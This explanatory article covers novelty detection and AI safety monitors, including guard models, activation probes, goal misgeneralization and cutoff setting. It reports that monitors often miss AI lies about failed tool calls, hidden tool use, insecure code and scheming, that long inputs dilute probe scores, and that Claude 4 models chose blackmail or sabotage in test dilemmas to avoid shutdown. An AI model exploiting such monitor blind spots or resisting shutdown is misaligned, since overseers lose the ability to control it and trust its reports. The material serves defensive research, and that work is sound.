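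Both distances start by averaging the representations of all the tokens in a text, which can hide novelty. In the researchers' toy example, each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each novel text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. This is combination novelty again, because the coordinates have the familiar values 1 and −1 in new pairs. AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to weight most heavily in each direction before it measures distance.

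### A distance that ranks language-model inputs backward

Even useful features can produce a bad novelty score. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers per text to summarize how a language model's activations change from layer to layer. It then calculated each new text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 ordinary texts, and tested whether hateful, toxic, spam or jailbreak texts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) were farther away.

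Text length was a serious confounder. Another detector in the comparison, which measures how spread out and shifted the activations are, found spam with an AUROC of 0.92, but it was mostly measuring length. Its AUROC fell to 0.53 when Saghir compared only spam and ordinary messages of similar length.

After matching for length, the distance from ordinary texts detected jailbreaks and spam with an AUROC of about 0.85 on the development data. On held-out hateful texts, its AUROC was 0.444, so a hateful text was closer to the reference than an ordinary one slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples scored 0.644 using the nine numbers, so they did contain relevant information.

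A group of texts can have a more distant center than another group and still be closer to the reference point on average. This is because a group's average squared distance from the reference equals the squared distance of its center plus its spread, which is the average squared distance of its texts from that center. Suppose the ordinary texts are centered on the reference with a spread of 9, so their average squared distance is 9. If the hateful texts have a center 1 unit away and a spread of 6, their average is 1 + 6 = 7. In Saghir's data, the hateful texts did have a more distant center but formed a tighter group.

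Reversing the score would improve detection of hateful texts but ruin detection of spam, and choosing the direction requires labeled examples of the kind of text to be detected. The ranking was also reversed when ironic tweets were the unusual group, with an AUROC of 0.435. These tests used texts that differ from a chosen reference set. The language model may have seen plenty of hateful and ironic text in training, so the results don't show how the distance would rank texts that were new to the model.

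### Axes that training chooses

Unlike an ecologist's variables, the axes of a representation usually have no names, so it is harder to judge whether a warning matters.

The axes also change as the network learns. Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify DNA sequences from bacteria and tested it on sequences from unseen classes. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC for detecting the unseen classes fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Training a model for longer would not change an unweighted distance between climates.

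Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inherent in using a classifier's representation to detect novelty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. **A classifier learns features that separate its training classes.** It has no reason to learn any others.
2. **If novel and familiar inputs have the same representation, no score based on it can separate them.** The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate on those classes. But because it gave dogs and cats similar representations, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.
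3. **Even when the representation does separate them, only some directions are useful.** The researchers took four ImageNet classifiers and kept only the directions that worked best for each set of novel images. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.
4. **The useful directions depend on the kind of novelty.** The best directions for detecting new kinds of object made the detector worse at finding textures and photographs of wild species.
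5. **Nobody knows in advance what kind of novelty will appear.** Familiar data alone therefore can't show which directions to use.

They conclude that these detectors measure whether an input has an unusual representation, not whether it comes from a new distribution.

Li and colleagues estimated how much error no detector could remove by training a linear classifier on the representations of images correctly labeled as familiar or novel. A real detector would not have these labels. The classifier still made mistakes on held-out images, and they treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible. On a difficult set of novel objects, the gap was over 5 percentage points even for their largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data.

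But a linear classifier isn't always the best detector. If novel representations formed a ring around the familiar ones, no straight boundary would separate the groups, but distance from the center would. The 5 points are therefore an estimate rather than a proven limit, and the overlap between dogs and cats is stronger evidence.

Knowing the direction of a shift can help detect it, even with a perfect description of the training data. Suppose familiar values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel values have the same distribution shifted up by 2. Distance from the familiar mean detects the novel values with an AUROC of 0.86. Someone who knew that novel values were higher could use the value itself as the score and reach 0.92. But that score would be worse than guessing if the novel values were shifted down by 2.

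Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. They added an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the new class. This worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training the classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Larger networks and broader training data helped, although progress on the hardest images was slow.

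These detectors find some kinds of novelty well, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles, so the evidence doesn't show that the whole approach is mistaken. But success on one kind of novelty is only weak evidence of success on another, and a detector can have a good benchmark average while missing a kind that the network's representation doesn't capture at all.

### Likely errors and new distributions

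Guérin and colleagues argued that catching errors matters more than detecting novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already treated these as two problems. They trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Its confidence separated its correct labels from its errors with an AUROC of 0.96, but separated newspaper text from blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61. Confidence was therefore a poor test for a new distribution, but if the model labels most words in blogs correctly, flagging them all would be pointless.

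Distance in the model's own representation may be suited to finding errors, because the final layer computes the model's answer from that representation. Inputs with nearly the same representation get nearly the same answer, and differences that the representation leaves out can't affect the prediction. Consistent with this, Bonnasse-Gahot found that images closer to training images were more often labeled correctly. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies the idea to robots. It calculates a Mahalanobis distance for each token in the last layer of a robot's control model and uses the largest one to predict whether the robot will fail at its task.

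Distance can also catch errors that confidence misses. *COOD*, by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, combined 19 scores, including confidence and several nearest-neighbor distances, to screen photographs for species-identification models. It separated familiar but misclassified images from novel ones. When a model that sorts photographs into eight broad groups, such as plants and butterflies, made serious mistakes with high confidence, the confidence score flagged none of them, as expected, while the combined score flagged 22%. The combined score needed examples of novel images for training, so its results may not carry over to new kinds of novelty.

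The same pattern appears in text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that perplexity indicated output quality reasonably well on familiar inputs but unreliably on novel ones. Combining perplexity with a novelty score worked much better for deciding when the model should withhold its output.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the conditions a system is meant to handle from those its model has learned. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the intended conditions. A European sign is within them, but the model may not have learned it, either because the sign is rare and the training data include too few examples, or because of how the developers trained the model. A warning would be useful in all these cases.

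This reply fails in the dog example because the network can only answer "airplane", "cat" or "truck", so it gets every dog wrong. A distance that can barely tell dogs from familiar images therefore misses these errors too. Distance in the model's own features can find errors that come with unusual features, but not errors that occur because the network lacks the feature that would have revealed them.

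### Features that never varied in training

The hardest case is a feature that had the same value throughout training. Suppose the five training sites keep their temperatures but each get 800 mm of rain. R is still at 24 °C and 550 mm, so it is drier than any of them.

A random forest can't split the sites by rainfall, because they all have the same rainfall. Shuffling the rainfall column changes nothing, so its importance is zero. The dissimilarity index then depends only on temperature, so R passes whatever its rainfall, as it did under the earlier temperature-only model.

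Rainfall would also get an importance weight of zero if it had ranged from 500 to 1,100 mm without affecting the species. In that case, the data would be evidence that rainfall doesn't matter within that range. When rainfall never varies, the data contain no evidence about whether it matters.

The crudest test, a range check, does better. It flags R because the training data contain only one rainfall value and R's is 250 mm lower. The MESS formula divides by the width of the training range, which is zero here, so software needs a special rule for this case. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem because its covariance matrix has no inverse. A common solution is to add a small amount to each variance. If we add 1 mm² to the rainfall variance, R's shortfall contributes 250² = 62,500 to the squared distance, which is large enough to flag R clearly.

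A neural network can remove this signal before anyone measures a distance. Suppose one of its internal units computes *b* × *r*, where *r* is rainfall minus the training average of 800 mm. At every training site *r* is zero, so *b* doesn't affect the error, and reducing the error neither increases *b* nor stops it from shrinking. Many networks use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If *b* starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 0.1% per step, after 10,000 steps it is about 0.0000005. R's missing 250 mm would change the unit's output by 2.5 at the start of training but by only about 0.0001 at the end.

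Dividing by a small variance no longer helps if the software adds 0.001 to that variance, because a change of 0.0001 then contributes only about 0.00001 to the squared distance. Without weight decay, *b* would keep its random starting value. A change in rainfall would then show up in the representation, but it could also alter the prediction in a way unrelated to the species.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. They divide an input into features that determine its class and independent features that identify its domain, such as being an X-ray. If all the training data come from one domain, the most compressed representation that still predicts the class contains no information about the domain. Real networks don't compress their inputs this perfectly, so for them the theorem describes only a tendency.

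The experiments suggest that the tendency is strong. For models trained on medical images, the miss rate for handwritten digits was 53%, even though digits are easy to tell apart from medical scans. Pretraining on varied images did not prevent the problem, because further training on a single domain brought it back.

The pretrained network, used without further training, had the opposite weakness. With nearest-neighbor distances, it missed an average of 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from unseen classes within the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore use a pretrained network first to reject images from other domains, then a detector based on the specialized classifier to look for unseen classes among the rest.

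The follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), examined eight single-domain data sets, including satellite images, tissue samples and clothing. In six of them, the representation used about as many independent directions as there were classes. Some information about the domain remained. In 28 of 30 runs on these six data sets, novel images had larger values than familiar ones outside the main class directions, but the difference was too small for standard distance measures to separate the two groups well.

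The researchers then trained the classifiers to reproduce some of a pretrained network's other features as well as the class labels. On average, this lowered the miss rate for images from other domains by 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for nearest neighbors, without reducing classification accuracy. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) instead constrains the representation during training so that novel inputs aren't mapped to the same place as familiar ones.

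A pretrained network helps only with features that varied in its own training data. For a table of climate variables, a simpler remedy is to keep the rainfall column for the range check, even though the model can't use it. That works only if someone measured rainfall.

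## Safety judgments on unfamiliar inputs

A model that judges safety can have the same blind spot as a species model whose training sites all had the same rainfall. Three kinds of learned judgment are at stake:

- A guard model labels a conversation safe or unsafe.
- An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the activations a language model computes during a conversation and returns a score for harm or risk.
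- An AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, in effect judges an action acceptable whenever it takes it.

### Failures held out of training

Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because developers have already trained them on huge collections of known ones. A tester would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably add them to the next model's training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on data that left out certain known failures, then testing the monitors on those failures. Their benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

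The restricted set contains 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. The benchmark holds out seven types of failure. In four of them, the prompts themselves are unlike those in training:

- jailbreaks
- lies about tools, such as claiming that a failed request to an outside program succeeded
- tool use that the AI hides from the user
- computer code with security holes

The other three pair ordinary prompts with unfamiliar replies:

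- scheming, in which the AI's written reasoning shows a hidden harmful plan
- extreme flattery
- "controlling" advice that subtly steers users into harming themselves

The researchers combined the guard model with two novelty detectors. One is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's representation in the guard model and those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, from a language model trained on the safe conversations. The combined score is

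combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall (the share of unsafe conversations flagged) on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set every cutoff so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
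|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
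| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

The reported averages include the familiar types, for which recall was about 91% with or without detectors. On the seven unfamiliar types, recall averages 31.3% for the guard model alone and 39.2% with both detectors. The gain on unfamiliar types is therefore slightly larger than the reported one, but it starts from a lower recall.

On familiar traffic, loosening the guard model's cutoff achieved nearly as much as adding both detectors. When the guard model alone flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its reported average rose to 44.1%.

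Adding detectors can also make up for using a smaller model, though not reliably. A guard model built on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors, just above the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters. But the larger model is ahead if we leave out the scheming set, where the smaller model caught more even without detectors (35.8% against 24.8%). In the Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, less than the 9-billion-parameter model without detectors.

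Feng and colleagues also trained five guard models and used the highest score. This method averaged 37.1%, worse than a single model, because the five models' scores were highly correlated. Comparing models failed at site Q for a similar reason, since both rules gave the same unsupported answer.

### A lie about a failed tool call

The benchmark's main example shows how a guard model can go wrong. A user asks an AI to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The AI's call to the list program returns an error, but the AI tells the user that the task has been added. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations containing them were safe.

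At least two rules fit such data. One is that conversations with tool calls are safe, and the other is that they are safe if the AI reports the result truthfully. The rules give different results only when the AI misreports a result, which never happened in training. The same problem arose at site R, where the training data couldn't show whether heat or rain mattered.

Novelty detection rarely picked up the error message, though it should have. The guard model flagged 0.6% of the lies about tools, less than the 1% of safe conversations it was set to flag. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this only to 2.7%. No method in the study flagged as much as 20% of either kind of tool deception or of the insecure code.

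Perplexity does badly here because it averages over the whole conversation. If a model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 1/3, the perplexity is 3. Lowering ten of those probabilities to 1/100 raises it only to 3.4. Flattery is easier to detect because it makes many words in a reply unusual.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance may fail because the guard model's representation leaves out distinctions that didn't matter in training. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because in their two-dimensional plot of the 32-billion-parameter model's representations, familiar conversations lay roughly along a line, while tool deception and insecure code lay far from it. The detector also produced its largest relative gains on these two sets, but they started near zero. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code, compared with 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks.

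Adding the two scores may be part of the problem. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the cutoff is 2. A conversation with a guard score of −1 is flagged if its distance is above 60, but one with a guard score of −6 is flagged only if its distance is above 160. Typical distances in the study were between 50 and 100, so a confident but mistaken "safe" score could keep an unusually distant conversation from being flagged. Flagging a conversation when either score crosses its own cutoff would prevent this, but both cutoffs would have to be stricter to keep false alarms at 1%.

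Training the guard model on examples of a related failure helped much more than a detector did. When the researchers added examples of hidden tool use to the training data, the model's recall on lies about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

Enough variety in training might make novelty detection unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the failure types and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six guard models with one extra failure type each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Both approaches use the same examples, so an advantage for the single model would suggest that variety itself helps.

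The single model caught more scheming than the group of six (82% against 58%) and more hidden tool use (41% against 24%), but fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The other four results differed by less than three percentage points. The comparison favors the group because each member flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. Variety may therefore help more than these results suggest. Even so, the single model caught only 1.9% of the insecure code.

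### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless, so the researchers measured false alarms on 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Perplexity caused false alarms on 10.9%.

The combination flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but only 2.7% of the lies about tools, so it was far more sensitive to a change of language than to the change that mattered for safety.

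The guard model's perfect result is also limited evidence that it judges Swahili conversations correctly, because it may label anything in Swahili safe. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test this.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data lowered its false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, without changing average recall. So few examples can be enough because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose 10,000 training conversations have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean along it. Their squared distance is 10²/0.01 = 10,000. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about 0.21, which reduces the squared distance to about 480.

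This change makes every conversation in that direction look more familiar, including harmful ones. The detector would then give a weaker warning about a harmful Swahili conversation, so catching it would depend more on the guard model.

### How novel the test sets are

These results are informative only if the training data lack the held-out failures. To check, Feng and colleagues used a language model to compare samples from the training and test sets with a description of each failure. It detected the failure in 93 to 100% of the test conversations. In the guard model's training set, it detected six of the seven failure types in 0.3 to 2.9% of conversations each, and the seventh, controlling advice, in 7.8%.

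The researchers attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the checking model. They may be right, but the matches make up 7.8% of 85,164 conversations, or about 6,600. Even if nine in ten were mistakes, the training set would contain over 600 examples of controlling advice. The guard model also caught this type of advice most often, although that may be because it resembles other harmful advice.

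The test conversations overlapped considerably with the training data in length and reading level, so a detector couldn't easily succeed by measuring length, the way one detector did with spam in Saghir's tests.

The underlying language models were trained on a vast range of text that includes some of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behavior counts as unsafe mainly from later training, so leaving failures out of that training is a realistic test. The results support this, since the guard model flagged none of the insecure programs despite whatever the models had already learned about code.

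### Probes on new kinds of text

Running a guard model on every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe takes much less because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the language model Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

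The probes' average AUROC on these collections was above 0.91, similar to that of monitors built on medium-sized language models, and the probes used about a millionth of the compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

A monitor can easily have both a high AUROC and a low recall. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to a recall of about 33% at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC summarizes performance over all cutoffs, but a monitor run on every conversation usually needs a strict cutoff.

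The tests may also have been easier than real use. GPT-4o labeled the test conversations, and the researchers left out those it rated as ambiguous or labeled with low confidence. In a separate check with prompts the researchers wrote by hand, single words could mislead a probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

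Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found much larger failures. They trained probes to detect requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs and conversations with several turns, and set the cutoffs on short inputs. They then tested the probes on very long inputs, mostly computer code. The harmless inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens.

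| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 sets of token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

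A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss harmful text in a long input. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 for an input of 100 tokens, but for an input of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, the same as for harmless text.

Using the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless input of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 tokens.

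The ten-token window did almost as well on long attacks as training on long inputs, which made training 22 times as expensive. The window works without long examples because it builds in the assumption that a short harmful passage remains harmful whatever surrounds it. This is often correct, but the assumption is weaker when harm depends on the conversation as a whole. The probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

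The two studies' results are compatible because they tested probes under different conditions. McKenzie and colleagues mainly changed the source and subject of the text, while the worst failures at Google came from a large increase in length. The Google study's harmless examples also included legitimate cybersecurity questions, which are hard to distinguish from harmful ones. In addition, AUROC can stay high when a change lowers every score in a data set, even if a cutoff chosen beforehand then misses most of the cases it was meant to catch. An average AUROC therefore doesn't justify the broad conclusion that probes generalize well, and the Google results don't show that probes fail on unfamiliar text in general.

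### The coin and the wall

An agent can make the same kind of mistake when it acts. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the wall. They could still avoid obstacles but were pursuing the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*.

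In training, reaching the coin and reaching the wall always happened together, so the rewards couldn't be used to tell which one mattered. A coin in the middle of a level is a case of combination novelty because the agent has seen coins and has passed through the middle of levels, but has never seen a coin there.

A little variety in training can resolve the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Most of the test positions were still outside the training range, but the agents had learned from training to pursue the coin rather than the wall. The right training examples can therefore make predictions outside the training range much safer, even if they don't cover the full range of test inputs.

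Developers may not know which examples would help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to find them automatically using *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Training to reduce the largest expected regret puts more weight on levels where the agent's regret is highest. These could include levels where running to the wall means missing the coin. In simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The approach can help only if the level generator can produce levels where the two goals require different behavior.

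Another option is to learn from the new levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent continued learning in levels where the coins had been moved, without reward information, and generalized to the intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as one of prediction, and studies how training shapes the behavior of agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

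If training hasn't resolved the ambiguity, a detector might still flag the moved coin before the agent runs past it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by letting an expert agent choose the next action whenever a detector gave a warning. Detectors based on the agent's confidence mostly gave warnings at the far wall, after the agent had missed the coin.

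The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place familiar observations near a central point and uses distance from that point as a novelty score. It barely did better than the confidence scores when given the game image, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. Given the agent's internal representation instead, it did about as well as calling the expert at random. Its warnings had no apparent connection to whether the coin was in the middle of the level.

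To see whether better warnings were possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than the detectors, though training on the test levels wouldn't usually be possible in practice.

| Controller's input | Expert called, coin present | Expert called, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of time steps | 0% |
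| Agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that used the image had learned to detect the coin, while the one that used the agent's representation called the expert near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation contains no information about the coin. If so, a detector that relies on that representation will miss a change in the coin's position.

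The evidence for this is indirect. Calling the expert near ledges worked well, so the controller might have ignored the coin even if the representation encoded it. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the representation would be a more direct test.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the expert kept control for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and an ensemble-based detector again failed to beat random calls. Two simple methods did best. One called the expert when the agent's confidence was low, and the other called with a fixed probability at every time step.

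The second method doesn't examine the level. It works because an agent that misses the coin spends longer in the level, which gives the method more chances to call the expert. Confidence probably did better than in the earlier study because the expert could now go back for the coin, even if the warning came at the wall. As Plaut notes for the fixed-chance method, this depends on the wall being harmless. A warning there would be useless if touching the wall killed the agent.

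Even an early warning wouldn't show what the agent should do. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then encounters a vase. A detector might flag the vase as new, but the robot can't learn from its training data whether breaking the vase is bad.

### Which safety training carries over

Language-model agents face the same problem in more complicated situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, but in the dilemmas they used tools and acted on their own. The researchers concluded that this difference largely explained the behavior. They suggest that the models fell back on expectations from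 their original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs, in situations that safety training did not cover well enough.

They tested whether additional training would reduce the rate of such choices in Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
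| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats resemble the test less than the similar dilemmas do, because in them a person faces the choice and the AI only gives advice. Yet training on them produced the same result with 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated audit. Training on the similar dilemmas lowered the rate on the test but did not improve results on held-out audits.

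The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice data to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, almost as high as without any additional training, so the chat format alone doesn't explain why the advice data worked. The researchers think it worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, though they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

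Similarity to the training data would have been misleading in this case. The dilemmas are closer in format to the training scenarios than to the advice chats, but much less of the advice data was needed. As with the straight line and the random forest, what a model has learned matters as well as how far the input is from the training data.

The researchers also widened the coverage of ordinary safety-training chats by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The tasks never required the tools, but the change produced a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas. The researchers caution that tests cover only some situations, so a rate of zero for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, doesn't rule out harmful actions in others.

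Models trained on the same examples can even learn different values. In a study of model spec midtraining, researchers at Anthropic first trained models on documents describing different values, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model generalized from these preferences according to the values in its own documents, including in unrelated areas such as art and transportation. A novelty score that compares a new request only with the text of the cheese examples would be the same for each model, although the models would respond differently.

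## Setting the cutoff and acting on a warning

All of these monitors return a continuous score. To act on it, someone has to choose a cutoff and decide what happens to inputs beyond it.

### Four ways to choose a cutoff

MESS and ExDet use the edge of the training data. The area of applicability uses the largest distance found in cross-validation, after removing outliers. Shape leaves the choice to the user, and MOOD sets a fixed false-positive rate. These rules can differ widely in how many ordinary inputs they flag. Suppose 1,000 ordinary inputs have novelty scores, and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution:

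| Cutoff | New ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Highest of the 1,000 scores | 0.1% |
| Highest score left after removing outliers, normally distributed scores | about 0.5% |
| The same, scores with the long upper tail of an exponential distribution | about 5% |
| Fixed false-positive rate of 1% | about 1% |

As with ExDet, a cutoff set at the sample's highest score becomes more lenient as the sample grows. A fixed false-positive rate makes the workload predictable but doesn't show how many bad cases the monitor catches.

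Setting a 1% false-alarm rate accurately also takes many harmless inputs. With 1,000, the cutoff is roughly the tenth-highest score, so it depends on a few unusual inputs. The true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of such samples. With 5,000 inputs, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

*The Future Orchid Diversity of Great Britain and Ireland* (2025) varied Shape's cutoff with the size of each species' range, following Velazco, Rose and colleagues' *How far can I extrapolate my species distribution model*. It did so because widespread species probably tolerate more kinds of conditions. But an orchid may also have a small range because people destroyed its habitat. According to the study, its models probably miss some of the conditions the orchids can tolerate because they cover only the UK.

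An input can also fall inside the area of applicability because of a single unrepresentative training point. Schumacher and colleagues describe a new point whose nearest training point is an isolated member of one class, while most other training points nearby belong to another. Most algorithms would probably give the new point the wrong label. A user could spot such cases by their low local point density.

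### A million conversations a day

Suppose an AI service handles a million conversations a day, and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. Its monitor flags 1% of safe conversations and 45% of unsafe ones, which is close to the average recall of MOOD's combined monitor.

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 989,901 |

Only about 1 in 223 flagged conversations is unsafe, but the flag is still informative because that rate is about 45 times the average. If a person needs a minute to review each flag, the service needs about 21 full-time reviewers to find 45 unsafe conversations, and it still misses 55.

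Even if the monitor caught all 100 unsafe conversations, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make 31% of flags correct if recall stayed at 45%, but a stricter cutoff usually lowers recall.

Running a second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the unsafe conversations and 1% of the safe ones, about 40 unsafe and 100 safe conversations remain. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic for models as closely correlated as the five guard models in the MOOD study.

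The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the service uses the monitor. If 1 in 100 conversations were unsafe, perhaps because the service monitored only high-risk requests, 31% of the original monitor's flags would be correct.

The best cutoff therefore depends on what a flag triggers. A loose cutoff may be reasonable if a flag only starts another automated check, but blocking 9,999 harmless conversations to stop 45 unsafe ones is much harder to justify.

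### Cutoffs go out of date

A cutoff keeps its intended false-positive rate only while the scores of harmless inputs keep roughly the same distribution. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested whether this holds when developers update the language model that an activation probe reads. Shire and Kim trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through an updated model without changing the probe or the cutoff.

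The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table shows the largest increase and the one large decrease, both for versions of the open language model Mistral 7B.

| | Base model to chat model | Chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.01% to 15.12% | fell to about 1/18 of its earlier rate |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |
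| AUROC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

At the higher rate, the service with a million conversations a day would get about 151,000 false flags instead of 10,000. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, because it depends only on how the scores rank harmful prompts against harmless ones. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, AUROC stays the same but the cutoff flags 15% of harmless prompts.

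The false-positive rate also depends on the spread of the scores. If their standard deviation rises to 1.5 while the average stays the same, the cutoff flags about 6% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread together accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of the 63 cases for which they had registered predictions.

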